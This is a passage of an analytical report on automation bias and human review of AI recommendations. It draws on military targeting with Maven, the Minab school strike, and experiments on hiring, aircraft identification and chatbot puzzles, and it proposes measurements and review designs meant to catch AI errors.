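The same 86-second interval could therefore reflect either a glance or a careful investigation. Checking each of the 1,000 targets for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, which 17 people could do in one ten-hour day. If ten minutes was enough to open a recent satellite image and search for the building online, the number of targets alone didn't make it impossible to find the school.

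However, some reviews can be much shorter than the average. Suppose 20 reviewers have 400 hours between them and spend an hour on each of 300 mobile or dangerous targets. That leaves 100 hours for the other 700, or less than nine minutes each. If CNN's sources are right about the order in which analysts updated the records, the school was in the second group.

The Israeli military has said that it and the United States spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. By 11 March the United States had hit 5,500 targets and Israel 3,400. Even if many of those targets were found later, that time may have come to only an hour or two for each site on the original lists, including the time it took to identify it.

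Those totals also show that the first day was unusually intense. After the first 1,000 targets, American forces hit an average of about 400 a day until 11 March. A review team that was too small on 28 February might have been adequate a week later, so investigators should calculate the review time for the opening strikes separately.

Anyone checking how long the reviews took would need to know when each reviewer opened and closed each record. They would also need to know what the reviewer opened, because twenty minutes on the database entry would have been less useful than two minutes comparing a current image with an old one. The date of the latest image, the alerts and the name of anyone who overrode them would show whether the reviewer had reason to doubt the record.

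The number of targets that reviewers removed also helps show whether they were catching errors. If officials rechecked a random sample of the opening targets against current images and found that 3% were no longer military sites, reviewers should have removed about 30 of every 1,000. If they removed none, they weren't catching errors, however long they spent. The sample would also show whether Minab was an isolated mistake. Aydogan reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old.

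### Does speed protect civilians?

One reasonable argument is that faster software makes strikes safer, because planners who need less time to collect data and prepare an attack can spend more time checking who is in the building. Cooper told reporters that AI helps leaders make "smarter decisions faster". The opposing argument is that commanders will use the saved time to attack more targets.

Suppose a staff has 1,000 hours before a campaign. Without the software, each target takes five hours to prepare and one hour to check. The software cuts the preparation to half an hour. The last two columns are based on the assumption that longer checks catch more mistakes, and the percentages are invented.

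| How the staff uses the software | Check per target | Targets | Share that are wrong | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 1 hour | 167 | 2% | 3 |
| Same number of targets, longer checks | 5.5 hours | 167 | 1% | 2 |
| Same checks, more targets | 1 hour | 667 | 2% | 13 |
| Shorter checks, even more targets | 10 minutes | 1,500 | 4% | 60 |

The same software can reduce or increase the number of mistaken strikes. In the third row, the error rate stays at 2%, but four times as many strikes produce four times as many mistakes. The staff would have to cut the error rate to 0.5% to keep the total at three.

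The known facts about the opening of the war fit the second argument better. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time available to finalise targets. Central Command had almost eliminated its civilian-harm team. Two people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that the software was speeding up the campaign, and nobody has reported that it lengthened the checks. But the Post also reported that the United States was bringing in more analysts to vet targets. Commanders who wanted a large opening assault might also have ordered one without Maven, with even less time for each check.

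The time that software saves in targeting is useful only if the military has people qualified to use it. In The Decoder, Shanahan describes targeting as a profession that withered while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and says that already in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

Supporters of speed could argue that the number of mistaken strikes in one day is the wrong measure, because an intense first week may reduce total deaths if it shortens the war, even if it includes more mistakes. The Post's sources said the faster pace reduced Iran's ability to strike back. The argument may hold in some wars, but it depends on how long the war would have lasted at a slower pace, which nobody can observe. It also doesn't justify skipping a ten-minute check that would barely have slowed the campaign.

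Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers but get more attention for them. The comparison works only if the technology is used about as much as what it replaces. A commander with faster software may well attack four times as many targets, while people don't usually drive four times as far because a car is safer. Albergotti also warns that automation could cause deadly errors on a larger scale.

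There is little direct evidence on civilian deaths. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He describes an attack in Barisha, Syria, during the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

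Without the detection, the commander might never have considered attacking the vehicle. The software therefore made an extra strike possible, but it provided no evidence of who was inside.

A rise in civilian deaths after the military introduced Maven wouldn't prove that the software caused it, since the fighting may have intensified or moved into cities at the same time. A fair comparison would match strikes planned with Maven to strikes planned without it in the same war and against the same kinds of targets. It would count civilian deaths both per strike and in total, because total deaths can rise even as deaths per strike fall. It would also record how many minutes of checking each target received before and after the software arrived, to show whether the military used the time it saved for more checking.

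## Measuring whether reviewers rely on AI too much

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much, but nobody has published figures that would show it. To measure over-reliance, an organisation has to know when the AI was wrong and what the reviewer did in those cases. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, with résumés, pictures of aircraft, simulated air strikes and logic puzzles. Some groups of participants followed bad advice most of the time, while others were more reluctant to trust a machine than a person. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things.

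### Two rates and what they add up to

The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer follows. The under-reliance rate is the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer rejects. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 160 of them. She follows 95% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones.

| | AI right (160 cases) | AI wrong (40 cases) |
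|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows the AI | 152 correct decisions | 30 wrong decisions |
| Reviewer rejects the AI | 8 wrong decisions | 10 correct decisions |

Together they get 162 cases right, or 81%. The AI alone would have got 80%, so the reviewer has gone through 200 cases to add two correct decisions. If she cut her over-reliance rate to 40%, she would catch 24 of the AI's errors instead of 10, and the pair would get 176 cases right, or 88%. The general formula for yes-or-no cases is:

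correct decisions = right answers × (1 − under-reliance rate) + wrong answers × (1 − over-reliance rate)

A reviewer improves on the AI only if she catches more errors than she introduces. In this example she rejects eight right answers, so she has to catch at least nine wrong ones. This gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI were right in 190 cases, she would reject nine or ten right answers at the same 5% under-reliance rate, and would have only ten errors to catch. With an over-reliance rate of 40% she would catch six, and the pair would do worse than the AI alone. She might still be worth employing, because the formula counts all errors equally and some do more harm than others. Stopping six strikes on the wrong building could easily justify delaying ten legitimate ones.

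Many organisations can already calculate how often reviewers agree with the AI. In the example, that rate falls from 91% to 84% when the reviewer improves. But the rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers agree because the advice is good or because they check it poorly.

| AI's right answers | What the reviewer does | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 of 200 | Follows every right answer and rejects every wrong one | 91% | 100% |
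| 160 of 200 | Follows 95% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones | 91% | 81% |
| 160 of 200 | Approves 91% of answers without reading them | 91% | 75% |

A reviewer who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have made the mistake independently. Researchers can allow for this by giving the same cases to people who have no AI. They can also ask reviewers for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, then count how often they switch. Counting switches produces lower figures because it leaves out reviewers who were wrong from the start.

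### Hiring with a biased adviser

The University of Washington experiment on hiring, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), compared people's choices with and without AI. It analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Names and club memberships suggested that two candidates were White and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, depending on the scenario. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which someone picked him. In every remaining trial, the participant therefore picked two people from one group and one from the other.

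The 16 occupations ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Participants first chose without advice, then completed three more scenarios with recommendations that the researchers had invented but presented as AI-generated. Some recommendations were balanced. Others were moderately biased, either matching the bias the researchers had measured in real résumé-ranking models or reversing it. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

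The table shows how often White candidates came out ahead in the AI's recommendations and in people's choices.

| Advice | High-paid jobs: AI | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
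| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When it was severe, they resisted it a little, departing from the recommendations by 9 to 15 percentage points.

The well-known 90% figure comes from the severe condition and isn't an over-reliance rate. The candidates were equally good, so no single choice was wrong, and a participant with four minutes could reasonably use the recommendation to break a tie. The harm shows up only across many decisions, when the same group keeps losing the ties, so a recruiter who checks each shortlist separately may never notice it.

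People were also poor judges of how much the AI influenced them. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates for high-paid jobs, even participants who said its recommendations were of poor quality were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than when they had no advice. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, but this analysis was exploratory and most participants weren't professional recruiters.

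Wilson and colleagues also studied the effect of taking an implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training. People sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can, and their reaction times are supposed to reveal associations between, say, race and social status. Some participants took the test before choosing candidates and others took it afterwards. Among those who took it first, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in high-paid jobs was about 13% higher, and preference for Asian candidates in low-paid jobs was about 13% lower.

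The evidence is weak for the abstract's suggestion that this could be a remedy. The order of the tasks had a significant overall effect that depended on the type of job, but no individual comparison was significant after correction. The effect was also on which candidates people preferred for which jobs, so it doesn't show that the exercise made anyone less likely to follow the AI.

### Identifying aircraft

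In two experiments on aircraft identification, people gave their own answer before seeing any advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft.

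In most rounds, participants then received advice from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also told them that the adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The researchers made the advice wrong at random, about half the time. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they changed it after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. The estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. On this view, novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much,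 and experts are better at judging when to use it.

The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so the rate alone doesn't distinguish automation bias from good judgement. There were also few people at the expert end, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI fully correctly.

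*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, separates good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

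Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Kahn and her co-authors suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. There are other possible explanations. The public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widely used, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Each question had two possible answers, so 52% is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The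 statistical adjustment helps with such differences, but a comparison between two existing groups can't isolate the effect of military training. In the adjusted model, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow bad advice.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human or AI. Outside a laboratory, it is sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more, but it didn't help the cadets in this experiment because the advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others.

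The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the paper counts everyone who didn't change their answer as having rejected the advice, which could include people who had already given the right answer.

The number of rounds suggests that the analysis includes those in which the AI's advice matched the person's first answer. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should be about 1,560 rounds with advice, and the analysis has 1,592. Excluding the matching rounds would probably have left about half as many. Also, only about half of the advice was correct, so a figure of 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected roughly 90% of the correct advice, which is hard to believe unless many of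 them already agreed with it. The finding that cadets were misled less often doesn't depend on this count.

### Approving simulated strikes

The strongest claim of algorithm aversion in a military setting comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved a strike more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

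More detailed information about the recommendation removed the difference. The abstract calls these details "explainable AI" features and says they encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A commenter on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the paper, wrote that the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike. If so, the "explanation" was evidence an officer could weigh, which is more useful than a general account of how the software works.

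Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal scholars for assuming that commanders will defer to machines. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. He reports the direction of the results but not their size, so his account doesn't show whether the preference for human intelligence was large enough to change many decisions.

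People who prefer human advice can also have a high over-reliance rate with AI. Suppose officers approve 80% of the mistaken strikes that a human analyst recommends and 70% of those that an AI recommends. They trust the AI less than the analyst, but they still approve most of its mistaken strikes. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need scenarios in which the recommendation was clearly wrong and participants had evidence that could show it.

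For the same reason, the extra information could have had a good or bad effect. It helped officers overcome an unjustified reluctance if the AI's recommendations were sound, but if some were unsound, it may have made officers more willing to approve them. Equal approval rates for human and AI advice are consistent with both possibilities.

Another reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. The reader also pointed out that the paper cites reports of operators in Gaza approving Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. People who say in a survey that they would hesitate may not do so during a war. But the Gaza reports don't give an over-reliance rate either, since approval times alone don't show how often the recommendations were wrong.

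### Asking a chatbot for the answer

The highest rate of following wrong advice comes from an experiment with no military or hiring content. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Shaw and Nave ran three such experiments with a total of 1,372 participants.

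In the first, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants with access opened it in just over half of the trials. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| | Share of puzzles answered correctly |
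|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator for one step in a problem, because a person who surrenders to the AI stops evaluating the answer altogether.

The 80% figure overstates how many errors the chatbot caused, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Access to a chatbot that was wrong lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open it, this amounts to about 27 extra errors for every 100 times someone opened it. In most of the other cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have made the mistake anyway. An over-reliance rate of 80% can therefore come from a tool that misleads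 people or from one that repeats mistakes they would have made alone.

Trusting the chatbot may have been reasonable. Participants had no warning that it would be wrong half the time, and an ordinary chatbot would probably answer most such puzzles correctly. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the right choice. Even this deliberately unreliable chatbot raised accuracy, to about 51% if its right and wrong answers are weighted equally. However, participants' confidence rose from 65.3% to 77.0%, a larger increase than in their accuracy, and it didn't fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

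People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to. The second experiment added a time limit. Correct answers from the chatbot partly protected people from the limit's effects, but wrong answers still reduced accuracy. In the third experiment, people earned money for correct answers and got feedback after each puzzle. This improved their performance, but wrong advice from the chatbot still lowered it.

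### Why the results differ

Three of these experiments, including Skitka's flight simulator from the 1990s, measured how often people followed wrong advice, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Participants | Wrong advice followed | Did they have to answer first? |
|---|---|---|
| Wharton participants who opened the chatbot | 80% | No |
| Skitka's students with a flight aid | 65% | No |
| Members of the public identifying aircraft | 18% | Yes |
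| West Point cadets identifying aircraft | 8% | Yes |

The aircraft figures count only people who switched, which makes them look lower. But even if half of the public's first answers were wrong, the rate among people who could have switched to a wrong answer would still be only about 36%.

The pattern suggests that people follow bad advice less often when they have to commit to an answer first. Someone who has already studied the aircraft's wings and decided that it is friendly has a reason to question an AI that calls it hostile, while a person who opens a chatbot before working on a puzzle may have nothing to compare its answer with. This explanation fits the four figures best, but none of the experiments randomly assigned some people to answer first and others to see the advice immediately, and the experiments differed in many other ways. Committing to an answer can also make people cling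 to it when the AI is right.

How closely people follow AI also depends on whether they can see its errors. In the résumé experiment, no single document showed that a recommendation was biased, and people followed the recommendations closely. In the easier aircraft rounds, a glance at the guide could reveal a mistake. The Wharton puzzles complicate this explanation. Anyone could check the chatbot's answer with simple arithmetic, yet most people who opened the chatbot still accepted its wrong answer. People may miss an error that takes effort to find almost as often as one they have no way of finding.

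Time pressure doesn't explain the differences between the experiments. People had at most ten seconds to identify an aircraft and four minutes to compare five résumés, yet they were much more independent with the aircraft. In the Wharton research, people followed wrong advice even without a time limit. However, Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 points more often in harder rounds. Those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so either could have caused the increase. Relying more on advice may be the right decision when a wing is hidden.

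The evidence on expertise is mixed because the studies measured different kinds of it. Cadets were better at the task than the public, knew more about AI and followed less bad advice. Hiring experience made no clear difference in the Washington experiment. Scores on Shaw and Nave's reasoning test predicted resistance to wrong answers, but the test measured general reasoning ability rather than knowledge of a job. Being able to do the task without help probably matters more than knowing about AI. Researchers could test this by training some randomly chosen participants to identify aircraft and teaching others about AI's weaknesses.

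High stakes appear to make people more reluctant to trust a machine, as the Israeli personnel were when a strike would cause more collateral damage. But people made more independent decisions in the aircraft survey than in the résumé task, even though the survey's real consequences were no greater. In the Wharton research, paying people for correct answers didn't eliminate the effect of bad advice. Stakes may therefore affect how willing people are to accept a recommendation without improving their ability to tell good recommendations from bad.

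Automation bias and algorithm aversion seem to conflict partly because studies of them make different comparisons. The Israeli researchers compared trust in AI with trust in human analysts, while Wilson and colleagues compared choices made with and without advice. A recruiter could trust software less than a colleague, as the Israeli personnel did, and still follow most of the software's biased rankings, as the Washington participants did.

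The same person can also have high rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance. Suppose a reviewer accepts 70% of an AI's answers without looking at the cases. She will follow 70% of its wrong answers and reject 30% of its right ones. Training her to accept fewer answers would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so she needs to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

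### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments followed people through months of routine work. Participants in the aircraft studies made ten decisions each, and the résumé task had four scenarios. An analyst who approves 5,000 correct detections has far more opportunity to become complacent than these participants did, and research on automation suggests that she probably will.

The AI was also wrong much more often than most organisations would tolerate, with about half of its advice wrong in the aircraft and Wharton studies. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day with software that is wrong 2% of the time encounters one error a day. If consistently accurate software makes people check less, as Lyell and Coiera reported, experiments with frequent errors will underestimate over-reliance in such a job. On the other hand, an organisation can give its staff better training and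 evidence than a short online experiment provides.

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it also can't show how fatigue affects a targeting officer at the end of a 12-hour shift. Participants didn't have to contradict a superior either. A captain who doubts a target that a general wants to strike may follow the AI because of the general, and an experiment with one person and one screen can't separate deference to the general from reliance on the AI.

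Mistakes in these studies could not kill a civilian or lose a war. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, but they also add stress. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes how the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by Patriot missile systems and their operators killed three people. These cases show that people in combat can reject good information from a machine and can also act on bad information, but they don't show how often each happens.

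Most of the studies also focused on wrong advice and didn't cover missing advice. The aircraft studies couldn't measure omission errors, because people who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. An intelligence analyst who never looks at an image because the software didn't flag it wouldn't appear in such data.

### Measuring reliance at work

An organisation can estimate its own reviewers' behaviour without relying on these experiments. It can start by recording every AI output, the reviewer's decision, the software version, the time the reviewer spent and the documents they opened. If reviewers give their own answer before seeing the AI's, the log should include that first answer too. These records can reveal a reviewer who approves a 40-page file in six seconds, but they can't show whether the approval was wrong.

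That requires the organisation to establish the right answer in a sample of cases. As in the audit of rejected promotion files, experienced staff should recheck these cases without seeing what the AI or the first reviewer decided, and with better evidence if possible. The sample should include both cases where the reviewer followed the AI and cases where she overrode it.

Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 cases in a month, follow the AI in 9,100 and override it in 900. The checkers choose 300 cases at random from each group.

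| | Cases in the month | Cases rechecked | AI wrong in the sample | Estimated AI errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer followed the AI | 9,100 | 300 | 49 | 1,486 |
| Reviewer overrode the AI | 900 | 300 | 167 | 501 |

The estimated over-reliance rate is 1,486 divided by all 1,987 errors, or about 75%. The organisation has to scale each group back to its real size because overrides make up half of the sample but only 9% of the month's cases. Adding up the two samples without scaling them would wrongly give 49 out of 216, or 23%. The same data give an under-reliance rate of about 5%. At ten minutes per case, the 600 checks take 100 hours.

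In some jobs even the checkers won't be certain. Two experienced recruiters may disagree about an applicant, and nobody may ever learn whether a suspected fighter belonged to a group. The organisation can have two people judge each case separately and report how often they disagree. It can calculate the rates from the cases they agree on, but those are probably easier, so the result may make reviewers look better than they are.

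The other method is to give reviewers cases with known answers and deliberately wrong AI outputs. This is faster than waiting for real errors when the AI is usually right. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer has to handle an average of 2,000 cases to encounter 40 errors. A reviewer who follows eight out of ten planted errors could have a true over-reliance rate from about 49% to 94%. If she follows 30 out of 40, the range narrows to about 60% to 86%. That is enough to distinguish her from a colleague who follows 16 out of 40, but not to rank a whole office.

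Planted errors have to be rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. If a fifth of the AI's outputs suddenly become wrong, the test will measure how well people work when they are suspicious. A team can keep the errors rare and pool results from many reviewers. It should also run the test at different times, including near the end of long shifts. The system must remove test cases before anyone acts on them, because a false target on a live strike list would be far more dangerous than the overreliance the test was meant to measure.

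Some reviewers should judge the same cases without any AI output. If 30 out of 40 people accept a wrong answer from the AI, but 12 out of 40 make the same mistake without it, the advice accounts for about 18 of the errors. The other 12 suggest that the task is hard or that reviewers need more training in it. The test should include cases the AI failed to flag. How often reviewers miss these cases and how often they approve a false alarm should be reported separately, because an average of the two could hide the more dangerous mistake.

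The experiments give little reason to trust reviewers' answers about whether they rely too much on the AI, although asking them is easier. Participants in Washington followed recommendations they considered poor, and those at Wharton became more confident when they used a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

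## Designing a review that catches errors

An organisation can easily tell reviewers to be more careful, but it has more control over their working conditions than over their attention. It decides which cases they receive, what evidence they can open, how long they have, and what happens to a case if they do nothing.

### Choosing what to review

A full review is worth the time when a mistake would do serious harm and the reviewer has a real chance of finding it. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a ten-minute review catches half of its errors. Stopping one error then takes 100 reviews, or almost 17 hours of work. That is little time to spend preventing an error that would have destroyed a clinic, but a lot for one that would have misfiled a document.

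A review limited to outputs with low confidence scores would miss errors made with high confidence, such as those of the Air Force targeting system that was right a quarter of the time. It is safer to review every output that could lead to irreversible harm, whatever its score, along with a random sample of the rest. The sample should include cases the software passed over.

The organisation should write this rule before it is in a hurry. Civilian-harm specialists in the American military had come to review targets routinely, but their review was never mandatory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the specialists didn't examine the Minab site partly because of staff cuts and partly because of a decision to leave them out of the planning. It isn't clear that they would have raised doubts about the site, but the lack of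 a firm rule made the review easy to skip.

### Evidence the AI did not use

A reviewer who has only the AI's inputs can notice when the AI misread them, but not when the inputs themselves are wrong. To catch wrong inputs, she needs at least one source the AI didn't use, such as a new photograph, a phone call or an applicant's work sample. Collecting this evidence often costs more than the reviewer's time does.

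Hiring another reviewer to look at the same screen is a poor substitute. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and two reviewers each miss 30% of them. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only nine. If an outdated photograph fools them both, they can miss the same 30. In between, the result depends on the correlation, r, between their misses:

share that both miss = 0.09 + 0.21 × r

If the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.5, about 20 errors get past both. The second reviewer catches about ten that the first missed, half as many as an independent reviewer would catch for the same salary.

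The same reasoning applies to longer chains of approval. The Los Angeles Times lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews among the people who traditionally take part in an American strike. If six reviewers each missed 30% of errors independently, fewer than one error in 1,000 would get past them all. A real chain is unlikely to do that well, because the later reviewers rely on what Maven produces from the original intelligence. If the record describes the school as a naval facility, a lawyer who correctly concludes that naval facilities are lawful targets will still leave the school on the list.

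A second reviewer should therefore have different evidence and shouldn't know what the first one decided. But adding a reviewer can also block more correct outputs. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs and either can block a case, together they will block almost 10%. Someone with enough time and authority has to settle their disagreements.

### Judging before or after the recommendation

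People seem to follow bad advice less often when they have to give their own answer before seeing the software's, although none of the experiments on reliance tested the order directly. Judging first takes away much of the time the software was supposed to save, and some reviewers will defend a wrong first answer against good advice. It makes most sense for decisions that a person can make without help and that would be hard to reverse. For routine cases, reviewers could judge a random tenth before seeing the recommendation and see it immediately in the rest. Comparing the two groups would also show whether the order matters in that job.

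The software could also present the evidence without recommending anything. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. For example, the software could show an intelligence analyst two satellite images side by side and hide its label, "missile depot", until she has written her own.

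### Showing uncertainty and old data

People also tend to rely more on automation when it doesn't show a confidence level for each case. A confidence score can help if the organisation has checked it against known answers. It shouldn't replace information about the age of the data, because software can give a high score to its identification of a building that has changed since the photograph was taken.

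The screen should show the date of the evidence itself. Analysts reviewed the Minab record several times without correcting it, so a "last reviewed" date could have made a years-old description look recent.

Review software could respond to an out-of-date record by displaying a warning or by blocking approval until someone attaches a recent image. Airliners use both approaches. An Airbus prevents the pilot from exceeding certain limits, while a Boeing gives a warning that the pilot can override. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is inherently better. CNN reported that commanders set aside warnings about old data before the Iran war, which is a reason to block approval. But a block would delay some legitimate strikes, and staff in a hurry might attach any image to get past it.

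### Written reasons, minimum times and queue limits

If a reviewer can approve a case with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, she will be tempted to approve. Both decisions should therefore require a short reason that names a piece of evidence. "Image from Tuesday shows military trucks and no civilian entrance" gives a later checker something to verify, unlike "looks correct." Writing reasons for the 1,089 flags in the earlier screening example would take about 18 hours at one minute each. The reviewer has to write them herself, because explanations supplied by software don't reliably reduce automation bias and have sometimes increased it.

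Reviewers also need to know what they will be held accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which accountability reduced errors of both commission and omission, but only when participants were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A manager who praises reviewers for clearing the queue makes them accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

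A minimum review time should be long enough for the reviewer to open the independent evidence and read it. A timer alone won't ensure this, because the reviewer can do something else until it runs out. The time also has to fit the size of the queue. Four reviewers who each spend six hours a day on ten-minute cases can review 144 cases a day. If the software flags 400 in a day, the organisation can hire more people, raise the threshold or let the other 256 wait. It shouldn't let flags take effect automatically when their time runs out.

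Military software can easily exceed such a limit. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 with them, while people's ability to check the results was eroding (GZERO Media, 2026). Checking 5,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take 84 people working ten-hour days.

Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) suggest that people may be unable to keep up with these systems. But commanders don't have to strike everything the software can process. O'Connor puts the number of targets struck in the first month at 13,000, or about 430 a day. At that rate, eight people could have spent ten minutes reviewing each target, although the opening day would have needed more people.

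### Test cases, overrides and a stopping rule

Planted cases with known answers help an organisation measure over-reliance and can train reviewers. When a reviewer approves a planted error, the organisation should show her the missed evidence while she still remembers the case. If most of the team misses the same error, the screen or the instructions are probably at fault. Planted cases take time to write and review.

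An override log records each case where a reviewer rejected the AI's output, with the reason and, if it becomes known, the right answer. The log can't work if the organisation doesn't record when AI was involved. According to Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*, an official boasted after American strikes in Iraq in February 2024 that AI had helped to identify the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had helped.

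Corrections also have to reach the data that produced the error, which the 2019 remark about Minab never did. If a reviewer blocks one strike but the database stays unchanged, another reviewer may have to repeat the override the next time the site appears on a list.

Before the organisation starts using the system, it should decide how many errors would make it stop. Suppose it rechecks 200 approved outputs a month, considers a 2% error rate tolerable and would stop using the system if it found ten or more errors. With a true error rate of 2%, it would stop needlessly in fewer than one month in 100. If the rate rose to 8%, it would have about a 96% chance of stopping that month. With a stricter limit, it would stop sooner but have more false alarms.

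Monthly samples are too slow to guard against a catastrophe, so one sufficiently serious error should also stop the system. In the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson argues that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause would hinder military operations, and an enemy could try to provoke one. A commander could limit the disruption by suspending the system only for the kind of target involved in the error, such as fixed sites identified from old records.

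### Prompts to doubt

Jovchevski and colleagues at Delft University of Technology discuss two ways of building doubt into the software. One is a reflection machine, an idea they take from Pim Haselager and colleagues. It asks the reviewer questions before she can act on a recommendation, but doesn't propose an answer of its own. It might ask why the system made the recommendation, what else could explain the evidence and what the system may have overlooked.

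A defeater gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the output. Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman distinguish undercutting defeaters, which challenge the reliability of the data, from rebutting defeaters, which offer evidence for a different conclusion. If a chatbot concludes that a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear programme, a warning that the manifest is a poor machine translation would be an undercutting defeater, and a purchase order from a food-packing company would be a rebutting one. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias because they show the reviewer the contrary evidence.

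One objection is that reviewers might come to rely on the reflection machine instead. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it poses less risk because it asks questions and doesn't state facts. This reply is only partly convincing, because the choice of questions can also direct attention. A reviewer who answers five questions about a phone record may feel that she has covered everything, even though none was about who owns the phone.

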